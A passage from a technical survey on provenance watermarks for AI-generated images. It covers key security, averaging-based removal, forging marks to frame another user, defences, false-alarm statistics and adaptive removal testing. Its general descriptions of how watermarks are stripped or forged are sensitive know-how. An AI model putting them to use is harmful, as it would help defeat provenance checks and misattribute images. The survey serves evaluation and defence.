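Cayre and Bas also defined classes of security for an observer who has only marked images. The highest, stego-security, requires marked images $Y$ to have the same distribution as unmarked images $X$ under every fixed key $k$:

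$$p(Y \mid K = k) = p(X)$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $k$, so the images have the same distribution whichever key the company chose, and even a million of them would reveal nothing about it. Perfect undetectability with a fixed key therefore guarantees that the key stays secret from this observer. But the key can also stay secret when the mark is detectable. If the company stamped "AI" in the corner of every picture, anyone could detect the mark without learning anything about the key.

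This is the strongest theoretical link between steganalysis and watermark security, but it requires perfect undetectability, which no steganalysis score can establish.

Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, propose a simpler measure. An attacker, Eve, knows the whole system except the key. She collects $N$ marked images, estimates the key, and uses her estimate to write a chosen message into a new picture. The system is secure for $N$ images if, on average,

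$$P_{\text{attack}}(N) \le P_{\text{chance}}$$

where $P_{\text{attack}}$ is the probability that the company's detector reads Eve's message, and $P_{\text{chance}}$ is the probability that it would read that message in an unmarked picture. Gesny and Giboulot write $N$ as $\eta L$, where $L$ is the number of values the decoder extracts from an image. They call $\eta$ the security ratio.

They estimate that $\eta$ is about 1 for three keyless watermarks, Pixel Seal, VideoSeal and TrustMark. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes the company has kept the last layer of its decoder secret. With access to the embedder, Eve could reconstruct that layer from $L+1$ images.

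A steganalysis benchmark could measure a related property, how quickly a pattern becomes detectable, by fixing the key and reporting how $P_E$ falls as the number of marked training images grows. This would not show whether Eve could add the pattern to an image herself.

### Why adversarial examples are a separate problem

Eve can also make a small change that fools the decoder without learning the key. Gesny and Giboulot call resistance to this adversarial robustness and distinguish it from watermark security. A stolen key lets Eve write any message in any picture, whereas an adversarial change serves a single purpose and may not work on another image. They criticise Google DeepMind's SynthID paper for treating the two as one problem, but say it is the only paper of its kind to discuss security specifically.

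To measure adversarial robustness, they estimate how strongly a small change to the pixels can move the decoder's output. If $f$ is the decoder and $\epsilon$ the change, the Lipschitz constant $C$ is the smallest number for which

$$\lVert f(x+\epsilon)-f(x)\rVert \le C\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert$$

The constant is 1 for Broken-Arrows. The average estimates for small changes to 100 images are 120 for TrustMark, 595 for VideoSeal and 1,079 for Pixel Seal. This fits the earlier comparison, in which an attacker with the full model found Broken-Arrows much harder to remove. But the constants are only a rough guide, because multiplying all of a decoder's outputs by ten would make its constant ten times as large without making the decoder any easier to fool.

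A steganalysis score doesn't measure this kind of weakness. It bears on key secrecy, because both depend on regularities across many marked images.

### What remains after averaging

Suppose the company adds the same pattern $w$ to every picture. If $x_j$ is the original of picture $j$, the average of $n$ marked pictures is

$$\bar y = w + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j$$

When $n$ marked pictures are averaged, the pattern they share stays at full strength, while the differences between them increasingly cancel out as $n$ grows. If a pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across pictures, its average has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

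For example, suppose a pattern raises or lowers each pixel by 2 grey levels, $\sigma$ is 50, and the observer already knows the average brightness of unmarked pictures and subtracts it. The last column shows how closely the result matches the true pattern, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Pictures averaged | Remaining picture content | Strength of pattern | Correlation with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
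| 1 | 50 levels | 2 levels | 0.04 |
| 100 | 5 levels | 2 levels | 0.37 |
| 625 | 2 levels | 2 levels | 0.71 |
| 2,500 | 1 level | 2 levels | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 levels | 2 levels | 0.97 |

Suppressing the picture content, as steganalysers do, reduces the number of pictures needed. If a filter cut $\sigma$ from 50 to 5 without weakening the pattern, averaging 100 pictures would reveal the pattern as clearly as averaging 10,000 without the filter. If every picture carried a new random pattern, however, averaging would gain nothing, because the patterns would cancel out as fast as the content.

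Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024) tested this on 12 watermarks in *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?* They estimated a pattern from 5 to 5,000 marked images, then tested removal on 100 images. The attacker had the unmarked versions of the images in one setting and only unrelated clean photographs in the other. Neither setting required the key or access to the detector.

The attack worked on watermarks that add much the same pattern to every picture. The share of message bits read correctly fell to 57% for DwtDctSvd, an older frequency-based method, and to 24% for RoSteALS, a neural one. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Tree-Ring's detection rate fell from 100% to between 8% and 14%. Tree-Ring changes the whole scene, but its ring also left a faint ripple common to the pictures.

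Guessing would get half the bits right, so RoSteALS's bit accuracy of 24% means that the attack overshot and flipped most of the bits. The images therefore still carried information about the message. Gaussian Shading's bit accuracy fell to 56%, but the attack always left visible flaws in the images, so this is weaker evidence that the watermark can be removed in practice. For the other methods, averaging more than 50 images left virtually no visible flaws if the attacker had the originals. Without them, it took about 100 images to remove most flaws.

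### Marks that change with the picture

The six content-adaptive watermarks in the study, including HiDDeN, RivaGAN and Stable Signature, kept more than 95% of their bits or detections once the estimated patterns had settled. To see why, split the mark in picture $j$ into a part common to all pictures and a part that depends on this one:

$$w_j = \bar w + d_j$$

Averaging recovers only $\bar w$, because the $d_j$ cancel out along with the picture content. For HiDDeN, the estimated pattern shrank to zero when the attacker had the original images.

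The mark's pattern of plus and minus signs has to change with the picture, because placing the mark in busy areas isn't enough. If the embedder always used the same pattern and only made it stronger in grass than in sky, the average over many images would still show the signs.

In *Residual Transferability in Neural Image Watermarking*, Dong, Li and Wang (2026) measured how well different watermarks transfer between pictures. They averaged the exact differences between 100 marked pictures and their originals, added this average to unrelated pictures, and had the decoder read the message. If $a$ is the share of bits it reads correctly, the transferability is $2a-1$, or zero if that is negative. A score of 1 means the mark works equally well on any picture, and 0 means the decoder does no better than guessing.

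VINE scored 0.99 and MBRS 0.98, compared with 0.28 for HiDDeN and 0.08 for RivaGAN. RivaGAN's score rose sharply when Dong and colleagues replaced its adaptive mechanism with a fixed pattern. This is better evidence that a fixed pattern raises the score than the comparison between different systems.

These rankings differ greatly from the robustness rankings. VINE did very well in W-Bench, yet its mark transfers almost perfectly to other pictures. The older DwtDct method was among the six that resisted averaging, but in W-Bench a single regeneration almost always removed its mark.

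### A pattern that one image gives away

Tarhini, Noirault and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Watermarking* that Meta's WAM writes a nearly periodic pattern, which an observer can estimate from just one marked image. WAM is a public watermark without a key, and it can mark separate regions of a picture.

The tests covered removal and forgery by an attacker who had one marked image and no access to WAM's embedder or detector. Removal reduced WAM's detection rate to 20%, at a PSNR of about 35 dB. Forgery could make WAM's detector accept every clean picture that received the copied mark, at a PSNR of 45.6 dB. The forged marks were less visible than genuine ones, since WAM reached about 36.9 dB when it marked the same kind of picture. Both results assume that the attacked or forged picture carries the same message as the observed one, as it would if the message identified a user.

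WAM came second to SynthID-O in Google DeepMind's robustness test. Tarhini and colleagues suggest that its robustness and weakness may be connected. A system trained to survive damage and locate marked regions, but without a secret key, may learn to repeat the same pattern across an image. This helps the mark survive, but it also gives an observer many copies of the pattern in a single image.

### Forging a message that nobody can read

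Encryption hides a message's meaning but doesn't stop people from copying it. Gesny and Giboulot illustrate this with a company that has one permanent key and gives each user a different message. If a harmful picture turns up, the company reads the message to find out who made it. Eve wants the company to blame another user, Camille, and has one of Camille's pictures. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, she also knows how the watermark works, but not the key.

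In Gaussian Shading, Camille's encrypted message determines the signs of the starting noise. Anyone with a suitable diffusion model can estimate those signs from a picture. Eve can't decrypt them, but she can make a different picture from noise with the same signs, and the company will find Camille's message when it decrypts them. A rule against using the same noise twice wouldn't stop Eve, because she can change the size of every noise value while keeping its sign.

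Errors in recovering the noise don't offer much protection either. If 15% of the signs flip when Eve reads Camille's picture and another 15% flip when the company reads Eve's, about 25.5% end up wrong. On average, about 16 of Gaussian Shading's 64 copies of each message bit would be wrong, and the majority vote would still recover the bit.

PRC uses a different sign pattern for every picture, and outsiders may be unable to tell the patterns from random noise. But every pattern issued to Camille is valid, so Eve only needs to copy one. The copy works even if she can't detect the pattern, and in this scenario she already knows that Camille's picture carries a mark.

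Gesny and Giboulot therefore give both schemes a security ratio of $1/L$, meaning an attacker needs only one image. In their view, both schemes lack a secret carrier, a hidden location for the encrypted message. With PRC, the company could register every pattern it issues and look for repeats, but it would then need a record of each picture, which a watermark is supposed to make unnecessary.

### When robustness training makes forgery easier

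Designers often make a watermark more robust by distorting the marked images during training, so that the decoder learns to read messages from damaged images. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* whether such a decoder would also accept a forged mark more readily. They trained StegaStamp and HiDDeN with and without distortions, then tested forgeries based on a single marked image. The table shows the percentage of the victim's message bits that the decoder read correctly from the forgery. Guessing would give 50%.

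| Watermark and images | Trained without distortions | Trained with distortions |
|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp, everyday scenes | 67.9% | 95.4% |
| StegaStamp, faces | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| HiDDeN, everyday scenes | 53.3% | 62.9% |
| HiDDeN, faces | 55.2% | 68.9% |

The effect is strong for StegaStamp and less certain for HiDDeN. When the forger used 30 images instead of one, distortion training raised HiDDeN's figures by less than two percentage points. HiDDeN's decoder was also less reliable, reading only 83% to 89% of bits correctly from genuine images.

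Robustness training can also make the mark stronger, which by itself would help a forger, but this doesn't explain every result. One version of StegaStamp, trained on faces with small geometric distortions, changed the pictures less than the version trained without distortions (a PSNR of 33.3 dB versus 31.4 dB), yet forgeries based on 30 images carried 94.3% of the bits, up from 84.8%.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues propose an extra training goal that discourages the difference between the marked picture and its original from carrying the message by itself. It helped only partly. A forger with 30 images still forged 94.9% of the bits for the distortion-trained StegaStamp on everyday scenes, down from 99.0%.

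Dong and colleagues emphasize the network's design more than its training. HiDDeN and RivaGAN both train with distortions, yet their marks transfer poorly between pictures. The two studies are compatible, because distortion training may increase leakage in some designs while the design determines how much information there is to leak.

Dong and colleagues also offer CoverLock, a defence for existing watermarks. It computes a short code from the picture's content and combines this code with the message before embedding. The detector recomputes the code and undoes the combination, so a mark copied to an unrelated picture should yield the wrong message. Average forgery success stayed below 0.25% for each attack they tested.

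This reduces robustness somewhat, because an error in either the hidden bits or the code causes an error in the final bits. With error rates of 7.4% and 4.2%, about 11% of the final bits would be wrong. For VINE, average bit accuracy after ordinary distortions fell from 91.6% to 87.8%.

### Secret subspaces

Another defence is to give the message a secret carrier. SNW, the watermark that Gesny and Giboulot propose, uses a neural network that can embed and recover an arrow in a space of $L = 768$ dimensions. The key $U$ is a secret set of $M$ perpendicular directions in that space, one for each bit of the codeword $c$. The embedder writes

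$$v = \alpha\,\frac{Uc}{\sqrt M} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;q$$

where $q$ is a random arrow of length 1 in the remaining dimensions. The number $\alpha$ determines how much of the mark's energy carries the message and how much is camouflage.

Eve can collect many of these arrows and use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary unusually much or little. If the message directions stand out, she learns part of the key. When $\alpha^2 = M/L$, the variation is the same in all directions, so she learns nothing from PCA however many images she has.

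The share of the energy that camouflage takes from the message depends on how many of the 768 dimensions the codeword fills. With a 256-bit codeword, only a third of the energy can carry the message. If the recovered vector then has a correlation of 0.8 with the embedded one, Gesny and Giboulot's formula gives about 9% wrong bits, compared with 1% if all the energy went into the message. If the codeword fills all 768 dimensions, SNW needs no camouflage and could carry about 686 bits in an undamaged image, compared with 240 for Pixel Seal at the same PSNR. However, SNW's marks scored slightly worse on an automatic measure of visible differences.

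The guarantee covers only PCA and similar methods, and other statistics might reveal more. The key also didn't prevent copying at first. Adding the exact difference between a marked picture and its original to another picture transferred about 86 bits of information. Further training tied the mark to the picture and reduced this to 0.2 bits. A secret key doesn't protect against regeneration either. The heaviest regeneration tested left less than one bit in SNW and in each of its three rivals.

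Gesny and Giboulot's SSB scheme applies the same idea to diffusion noise. It hides the codeword along secret directions in the noise, so Eve can no longer find it by reading the signs. If a company used half of the 8,192 dimensions in the Sana generator and kept Gaussian Shading's sign rule, their formula implies that Eve would need about 17,000 images for PCA.

They can make this number infinite by assigning 0s and 1s to alternating bands 1.6 units wide, with each value placed in the middle of its band. Under their noise model, about 8% of the bits in an undamaged picture would be wrong with these bands, compared with 14% for the sign rule. But narrow bands tolerate less noise, and after strong JPEG compression the error rates would be 22% for the bands and 18% for the sign rule. The guarantee covers only PCA. If a user's message never changes, that user's starting noise doesn't average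 out to zero, so averaging could still reveal something.

### Choosing among several keys

*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that leaves the watermark unchanged. The company keeps $r$ keys and picks one at random for each picture. Its detector tries them all and accepts a picture as genuine only if exactly one matches. A forger who averages pictures without knowing which key marked each one will mix several patterns, so the forgery is likely to match more than one key.

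If each key matches a forgery independently with probability $p$, the chance that exactly one matches is

$$r\,p\,(1-p)^{r-1} \le \left(1-\frac1r\right)^{r-1}$$

With four keys, the limit is 42%. Adding more keys lowers it only slowly, and never below about 37%. The limit doesn't depend on how many pictures the forger has, but it assumes the forger can't sort them by key.

The measured results were much better than the bound. In a small study of Tree-Ring, averaging attacks always succeeded against one key, but only 2% of the time against four keys when the forger had at least 200 pictures. With five pictures, they succeeded 45% of the time, probably because most of the five sometimes shared a key, but these forgeries looked poor.

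The main danger to a defence that uses several keys is that an attacker could learn to sort marked images by key. Aremu and colleagues tested this on watermarked text, where an attacker who had learned to recognise the keys from labelled examples succeeded 65% of the time. They didn't run the test on images, but Gunn and colleagues found that a network could distinguish images marked with different keys for every watermark they tried except PRC. A steganalyser that can tell keys apart would therefore be a useful test of this defence.

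More keys also give the detector more chances of a false alarm. With four keys, it must hold each key's false-alarm rate to about 0.25% to keep the overall rate at 1%. That requires a higher threshold, which makes damaged marks harder to find. When the company used several keys, the detector missed 1% to 2% of genuine Tree-Ring images even without damage. An honest user who combines two genuine pictures could also trigger two keys, so Aremu and colleagues recommend reviewing such cases before calling them forgeries.

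Random keys don't rule out removal. Yang, Ci and colleagues found that averaging a collection of images with several different watermarks could still produce a pattern that removed the mark.

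## False alarms and images unlike the training set

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on images much like their training images, and half of the test images were marked. In practice, a detector must classify pictures from cameras, generators and editing programs that were not represented in its training data, and usually very few of those pictures are marked. Both differences can produce far more false alarms than a benchmark score suggests.

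### Mismatched photographs

Cover-source mismatch is a detector's loss of accuracy on images from sources absent from its training data. Steganalysts first used the term for images from unfamiliar cameras. In the experiment by Pibre and colleagues, such images reduced the rich model's accuracy to near chance.

A change in processing can increase a detector's errors just as much, even when the camera stays the same. For *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis* (2022), Abecidan, Itier and colleagues developed 1,115 raw photographs from one Canon model in 243 ways. They hid large messages in the resulting JPEG files and trained a simple detector on each version. The table shows the errors for two versions that differed only in how much noise the software removed.

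| Detector trained on | Tested without denoising | Tested with maximum denoising |
|---|---|---|
| no denoising | 5% | 77% |
| maximum denoising | 48% | 0.18% |

The detector could do worse than guessing, with an error of 77%, because it kept the threshold it had learned in training. A detector trained on the denoised images made almost no mistakes, so the images weren't difficult in themselves. Denoising and sharpening change the noise that steganalysers examine.

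Stronger detectors have the same problem. Abecidan and colleagues retrained JIN-SRNet, a pretrained network, on 64,000 ALASKA images and tested it on pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Its error was 43%, compared with 24% when it was trained on Flickr pictures. Training on only 11,000 images, processed in a few deliberately different ways, reduced the error to 34%.

Even a slight mistake about the JPEG quality setting can also make a detector much less accurate, according to earlier evidence cited in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own experiment shows that getting the setting right isn't enough. The researchers hid messages in pictures from three Flickr users, each with a different camera. Detectors trained on a user's own pictures had errors of 1% to 3%, but errors were 30 to 45 percentage points higher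 for detectors trained on ALASKA photographs with the same JPEG settings.

They then used 500 unlabelled pictures from each user to learn a small filter that imitated that user's processing. Training on ALASKA photographs passed through this filter cut the extra error to between 6 and 9 points for two users, but it remained at 24 to 27 points for the third.

### What counts as a source for a generated image

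*Natural Steganography* (2016) divides the making of a photograph into the scene, the device, the acquisition settings and the developing, and argues that fixing any part of this process can define a source. This division also fits the generated lighthouse fairly well. The prompt replaces the scene, and the generator and its image decoder replace the device. The sampler and its number of steps resemble the acquisition settings, while upscaling, cropping and compression correspond to developing. A company that updates its generator may therefore create a new source without changing the product's name.

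It is harder to say which of these matter most. In photographs, noise generally causes more mismatch than content does. That may not hold for seed-based marks, which can affect where objects appear.

Research on detectors of AI-generated images gives some idea of the risk. Guo and colleagues trained three such detectors on four datasets, each pairing one generator's images with ordinary photographs. Average accuracy was 29% lower on unfamiliar datasets. After training on the dataset with DeepFloyd IF images, one detector was right 99% of the time on that dataset but only 58% of the time on the one with DALL-E 3 images. The photographs also differed between datasets, so the generator may not explain the whole drop.

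*DiffStega* (2024) hides a picture by using a diffusion model to turn it into a different one. It reports a test of whether XuNet could tell the resulting pictures from general images without hidden content. XuNet could succeed by recognising diffusion output, as may have happened with CRoSS in Stego Battlefield. The ResNet-18 tests described earlier avoid this problem by using the same model for marked and unmarked pictures, but a network that does well on one generator may still fail on another.

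### WMD and its clean reference set

In *Finding needles in a haystack*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a detector called WMD that needs only a suspect collection, in which some images may be watermarked, and a reference collection of similar images known to be clean. It does not need the watermark's key or the labelled examples that steganalysts normally train on.

WMD trains a small network to give low scores to the reference images and high scores to the suspect ones. Clean images in the suspect collection look much like the reference images, so the two goals largely cancel out for them. Marked images have no counterpart in the reference collection, so their scores can rise. Periodically, WMD discards the suspect images with the lowest scores and trains a new network on the rest, so the marked share of the suspect collection grows.

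Pan and colleagues tested six watermarks on three datasets each, with 10,000 suspect images, 5% of them watermarked, and 10,000 reference images. They report the AUC, the chance that a random watermarked image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was above 0.9 in 11 of the 18 tests, including all three with Stable Signature. It was 0.81 to 0.82 for Tree-Ring. When a collection contained several watermarks, AUCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.91.

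These results depend on a well-matched reference collection. For an older frequency-based watermark on ImageNet photographs, the AUC was 0.97 with other ImageNet photographs as the reference, 0.96 with everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, and only 0.61 with celebrity portraits. Generated images were also a poor substitute for clean photographs. When they made up 80% of the reference collection, the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.70, depending on how Pan and colleagues generated them.

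WMD also achieved an AUC of 0.93 in detecting images treated with Glaze, a tool that adds faint noise to protect artists' work from imitation. A high score therefore means that an image differs from the reference collection, but not necessarily because it has a watermark.

### A classifier that names the watermark

The classifier by Bulychev and colleagues, from May 2026, uses labelled examples. It has one class for each of eight watermarking methods and a ninth for unmarked images. They started from a large network pretrained on ImageNet and used 500 images per class from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts and AI-generated images. They set aside 50 per class for testing.

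The overall accuracy of 95.3% given earlier was for those test images, and the 87.8% was for an unfamiliar set based on COCO. The error rate was much higher on clean images, but they made up only a ninth of each test, so they had little effect on these averages. The next table shows how often the original classifier and two versions meant to improve on it labelled a clean image as marked.

| Version | DiffusionDB | COCO | COCO, newer generator |
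|---|---|---|---|
| original | 14% | 34% | 93% |
| more clean training images | 12% | 23% | 73% |
| also trained on altered images | 8% | 32% | 47% |

The 14% comes from only 50 images, so the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 27%. The 93% comes from 500 images made with Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer generator than the one that made the training images. According to Bulychev and colleagues, the classifier failed on these images because it relied on what clean images from the older generator looked like.

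The classifier labelled most of these clean images as carrying Video Seal, so it is only weak evidence that it had found the mark when it recognised 98.6% of the newer generator's images that did carry Video Seal. The results for StegaStamp and RoSteALS are more convincing because the classifier recognised nearly all of their images from the newer generator and didn't usually mistake clean images for them.

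The third version had the fewest false alarms on the newer generator, but it detected only 24% of ZoDiac-watermarked images in the COCO set, down from 63%. Training on compressed and blurred images probably made it less sensitive to fine detail, including detail that reveals some watermarks.

### Checking that the detector has learned the mark

Mismatched images can distort a benchmark score. A detector does worse on test images that differ from its training images, which makes the watermark look harder to detect than it is. The watermark can also look too easy to detect if the detector exploits differences between marked and clean images that the mark did not cause.

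Such differences are easy to introduce by accident. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, found that two kinds of computer converted colours slightly differently, and that this changed some of the bits a watermark decoder read. A tester who prepared marked images on one machine and clean images on another could train a detector to recognise the colour conversion instead of the watermark.

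Several controls would expose a detector that had learned the wrong thing:

- **Processing without the mark.** The tester puts clean images through every step of the embedder except the marking itself. ZoDiac, for instance, rebuilds each picture with Stable Diffusion 2.1 while adding its pattern, so the clean images should go through the same model. If the detector flags them, it has learned the processing.
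- **Clean against clean.** The tester prepares two clean collections in the way the marked and unmarked ones were prepared, then trains a new network to tell them apart. It should do no better than guessing.
- **A generator left out of training.** The tester reports false alarms separately on clean images from this generator and on ordinary photographs.

Another good control is the test in which Gunn and colleagues trained a network to tell images watermarked with one key from images watermarked with another. Both sets use the same generator and watermarking scheme, so the network can succeed only by learning something about the watermark. Failure is harder to interpret, because a network might recognise a watermark without being able to tell its keys apart.

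### One million images, 1% of them marked

Steganalysis benchmarks normally contain equal numbers of cover and stego images. This is convenient for training and for calculating $P_E$, but the results are little help in judging how far to trust an alarm in practice.

Suppose a detector misses 10% of marked images and raises false alarms on 10% of clean ones, so its $P_E$ is 10%. In a test where half the images are marked, 90% of its alarms are correct. If it instead checks a million images, of which 10,000 (1%) are marked, it finds 9,000 of the marked images but also flags 99,000 of the 990,000 clean ones, so only one alarm in twelve is correct.

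If $\pi$ is the share of images that are marked, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-P_{MD})}{\pi\,(1-P_{MD}) + (1-\pi)\,P_{FA}}$$

The following figures keep the miss rate at 10% and change only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
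| 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| one in a million | 9,000 | about 1 | 99.99% |

Bulychev and colleagues' classifier had a 34% false-alarm rate on the COCO set, and at that rate it would flag about 337,000 clean images. WMD had better results, but at the threshold that finds 90% of Stable Signature images made from COCO captions, it still flags 11.8% of clean ones. In a collection of 10,000 images with 5% marked, it would raise 450 correct alarms and about 1,120 false ones.

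False alarms hurt some people more than others. An attacker who mistakes a clean picture for a marked one loses little, but a newspaper that makes the same mistake might publicly call a real photograph fake. The same is true of false alarms from detectors that look for traces of watermark removal.

### How many clean images a test needs

Suppose a detector checks $n$ independent clean images and raises no alarm. If its true false-alarm rate were $p$, the chance of this happening would be $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs that chance to be at most 5%:

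$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}$$

Supporting a false-alarm rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 clean images without a false alarm, and supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million. A single false alarm raises the requirement for one in a million to about 4.7 million images. Kazempourradi and colleagues give 3,688 images for one in a thousand because they use a two-sided confidence interval, which is slightly stricter.

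The images also have to be independent. Kazempourradi and colleagues count an image and its compressed, shrunken and cropped copies as one case, since a detector that wrongly flags the original will often flag the copies too. Their benchmark has 85 source images, so even a result of no false alarms can only rule out rates above about 4%.

A steganalyser's false-alarm rate has to be measured by testing the steganalyser on images, and a test only supports a rate for images like the ones tested. Even three million photographs wouldn't establish the rate for screenshots or the output of a new generator. Detectors with a key have another way to establish theirs.

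### Deriving the rate from the key

The earlier 100-bit example treated each bit read from an unmarked image as an independent coin flip. For a message of $n$ bits, of which at least $k$ must match, the false-alarm rate is then

$$P_{FA} = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,2^{-n}$$

No threshold gives a 16-bit watermark a false alarm rate as low as one in a million, because even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 unwatermarked images on average.

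The formula applies to one expected message. If the company compares each picture with a million users' messages, each with a one-in-a-million chance of matching, an unmarked picture has up to a 63% chance of matching at least one if the matches are independent. A detector that accepts any valid message also needs its own test. TrustMark's built-in detector accepts any valid message, and its variants raised false alarms on 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images in the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, who recommend checking for the expected message instead.

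One way to justify the coin-flip assumption is to choose the message at random. Even if a faulty decoder reads only 1s from every unmarked picture, a random 100-bit message will match about half of the bits. The formula is exactly right on average over all possible messages, whatever the picture shows and whichever generator made it. This is a major advantage over a steganalyser, which has no random key to average over. But a company with one permanent message draws it only once, and if that message happened to be almost all 1s, the faulty decoder would flag every picture.

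The alternative is to fix the message and assume that the decoder's outputs on unmarked images are unbiased and uncorrelated. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a test of this assumption for Stable Signature, TrustMark and VideoSeal, using a million unmarked images. The uncorrected outputs were biased, correlated or both. The measured false-alarm rates still agreed well with theory when the keys were random, but a key deliberately chosen to match the bias gave a rate of about one in a hundred, where the theoretical rate was one in a million.

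A correction called whitening removes the bias and the correlations. After whitening, the false-alarm rates agreed with theory for every key tested, on the original collection and on a second one of the same size. This was checked only down to rates of about one in a million, since measuring rarer false alarms would take more images. *The Stable Signature* (2023) reports a similar check with 1.4 million ImageNet pictures and ten random messages. The rates were close to theory, and slightly below it at the strictest thresholds. But they were averaged over the ten messages, so a high rate for one message could go unnoticed.

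For SynthID, Gowal and colleagues rely on real images instead of coin flips. They compare a picture's score $s$ with the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of clean calibration images and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

where the symbol # means the number of calibration images that score at least as high. The detector reports a mark if $p$ is no larger than the permitted false-alarm rate. The smallest possible $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, so a rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999 calibration images. The guarantee holds on average over different calibration sets, and only if new clean pictures resemble the calibration images, so cover-source mismatch can undermine it.

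For seed-based marks, the theoretical false-alarm rate depends on what inversion produces from an unmarked picture. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* reports that inverting 1,300 real photographs didn't give the bell-curve noise that Wen and colleagues assume for Tree-Ring. The calculated false-alarm probabilities were abnormally low, even after a correction to the original code, so a threshold based on them would raise more false alarms than the calculation predicts. Gaussian Shading avoids this problem by decrypting the signs of the recovered noise with its secret keystream. If the keystream is effectively random, the decrypted bits are too, even when the recovered noise doesn't follow a bell curve.

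## Testing removal with the attacker as the adaptive party

Unlike most false alarms, watermark removal is often deliberate, and an attacker can study a failed attempt and try something else. Steganalysis benchmarks already include an opponent who learns from failure, but it is the person hiding the signal. To test a provenance watermark, the tester has to give this role to the person trying to erase it.

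### Who adapts to whom

| | Hidden message | Provenance watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Who adapts | Anna, who embeds the message | the remover |
| Detector to escape | the warden's, without the key | the company's, with the key |
| What must survive the changes | the message | the picture |
| What nobody can change any more | pictures Anna has sent | every marked picture the company has published |

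In the min-max protocol, Anna commits to an embedder and the warden replies with the best detector. Here the company commits to a watermark and the remover replies, so the company's problem is

$$\max_{\text{watermark}}\ \min_{\text{remover}}\ \Pr[\text{the company still finds the mark}]$$

The tester fixes the false-alarm rate in advance and counts a removal as failed if it damages the picture beyond an agreed limit.

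The company can improve its detector at any time, and its embedder for future pictures, but it can't change the mark in copies that people have already saved. The original mark in a lighthouse picture published in 2026 has to withstand the removal methods of 2030. The remover has a milder version of the same problem, because the company can later examine an altered copy with a detector that didn't exist when the copy went online.

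Tests with ordinary edits don't cover an attacker who adapts. *Disentangle and Drop* (2026) states that "robustness to benign edits is different from robustness to a learned remover". Its remover learns to attack many kinds of watermark without access to the key, the message, the embedder or the decoder.

### What carries over from the min-max protocol

The retraining rule applies here too. Whenever the company changes its embedder or detector, the tester needs to train new removers, because the old ones may fail only because they were not trained on the new version.

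The pool of past opponents is also useful, although it now contains removers instead of detectors. If $\mathcal{R}_t$ is the set of all removers built by round $t$, the watermark's score is its survival rate against the worst of them:

$$S_t = \min_{R\in\mathcal{R}_t}\ \Pr\left[s_K(R(I_w)) > \tau_\alpha\right]$$

As long as the embedder and detector stay the same, a new remover can lower $S_t$ but never raise it. The score can't fall below zero, so it must converge, by the same argument that Bernard and colleagues used for detectors. But the limit may be far too optimistic, because the tester can only include removers that someone has built.

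Bernard and colleagues distinguish the detectors Anna assumes the warden has from those the warden actually has, and they see the whole history of steganography as a history of this mismatch. A company that trains its watermark against a few removers risks a similar mismatch with the removers attackers actually use. The final test should therefore use kinds of removers the company never trained against.

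Other parts of the protocol don't carry over when the roles are reversed. Anna makes several versions of each picture and sends the one that best evades her pool of detectors. A company could similarly issue the version of each new picture whose watermark best withstands its pool of removers, but this wouldn't protect the pictures it has already issued.

Anna can also practise on detectors she trained herself and compute exactly how they respond to each change. A remover can do this only with the company's detector or a good substitute, and the substitutes in WAVES were of little use against StegaStamp and Stable Signature.

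The protocol lets the warden use a different detector for each picture, which Bernard and colleagues admit is unrealistic and too pessimistic for Anna. The equivalent assumption for removal is that the attacker can use the most effective remover for each picture. Suppose two removers each work on a different half of the pictures. An attacker who can query the company's detector can try both on every picture and remove every watermark, but an attacker with no feedback has to choose one remover and succeeds on only half. The benchmark should therefore use the most effective remover for each picture only when the attacker can query the detector, and otherwise the remover that is most effective on average.

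### What Pixel Seal trains against

A company can also train its watermark against an opponent before publishing anything. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses what its subtitle calls "adversarial-only training". The adversary is a discriminator, a network that learns to tell marked images from unmarked ones while the embedder learns to make them indistinguishable. It does not try to remove the watermark. A discriminator is similar to a steganalyser, so *Pixel Seal* shows how training a watermark to evade one affects robustness.

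Souček and colleagues vary how hard it is to hide the watermark from the discriminator by amplifying it in the discriminator's input. The table shows the results on 100 photographs, each cropped, compressed and changed in brightness.

| Pressure from the discriminator | Message bits read correctly | PSNR of marked image |
|---|---|---|
| none | 97% | 44.9 dB |
| mark halved | 96% | 46.2 dB |
| standard | 94% | 47.0 dB |
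| mark exaggerated 2.5 times | 86% | 50.1 dB |

Stronger pressure to evade the discriminator made the mark fainter and less robust, as the simple model of signal strength predicts. The lower robustness mainly makes the message harder to read. A detector could usually still confirm that the mark is present, because 86% of Pixel Seal's 256 bits match, far more than would match by chance.

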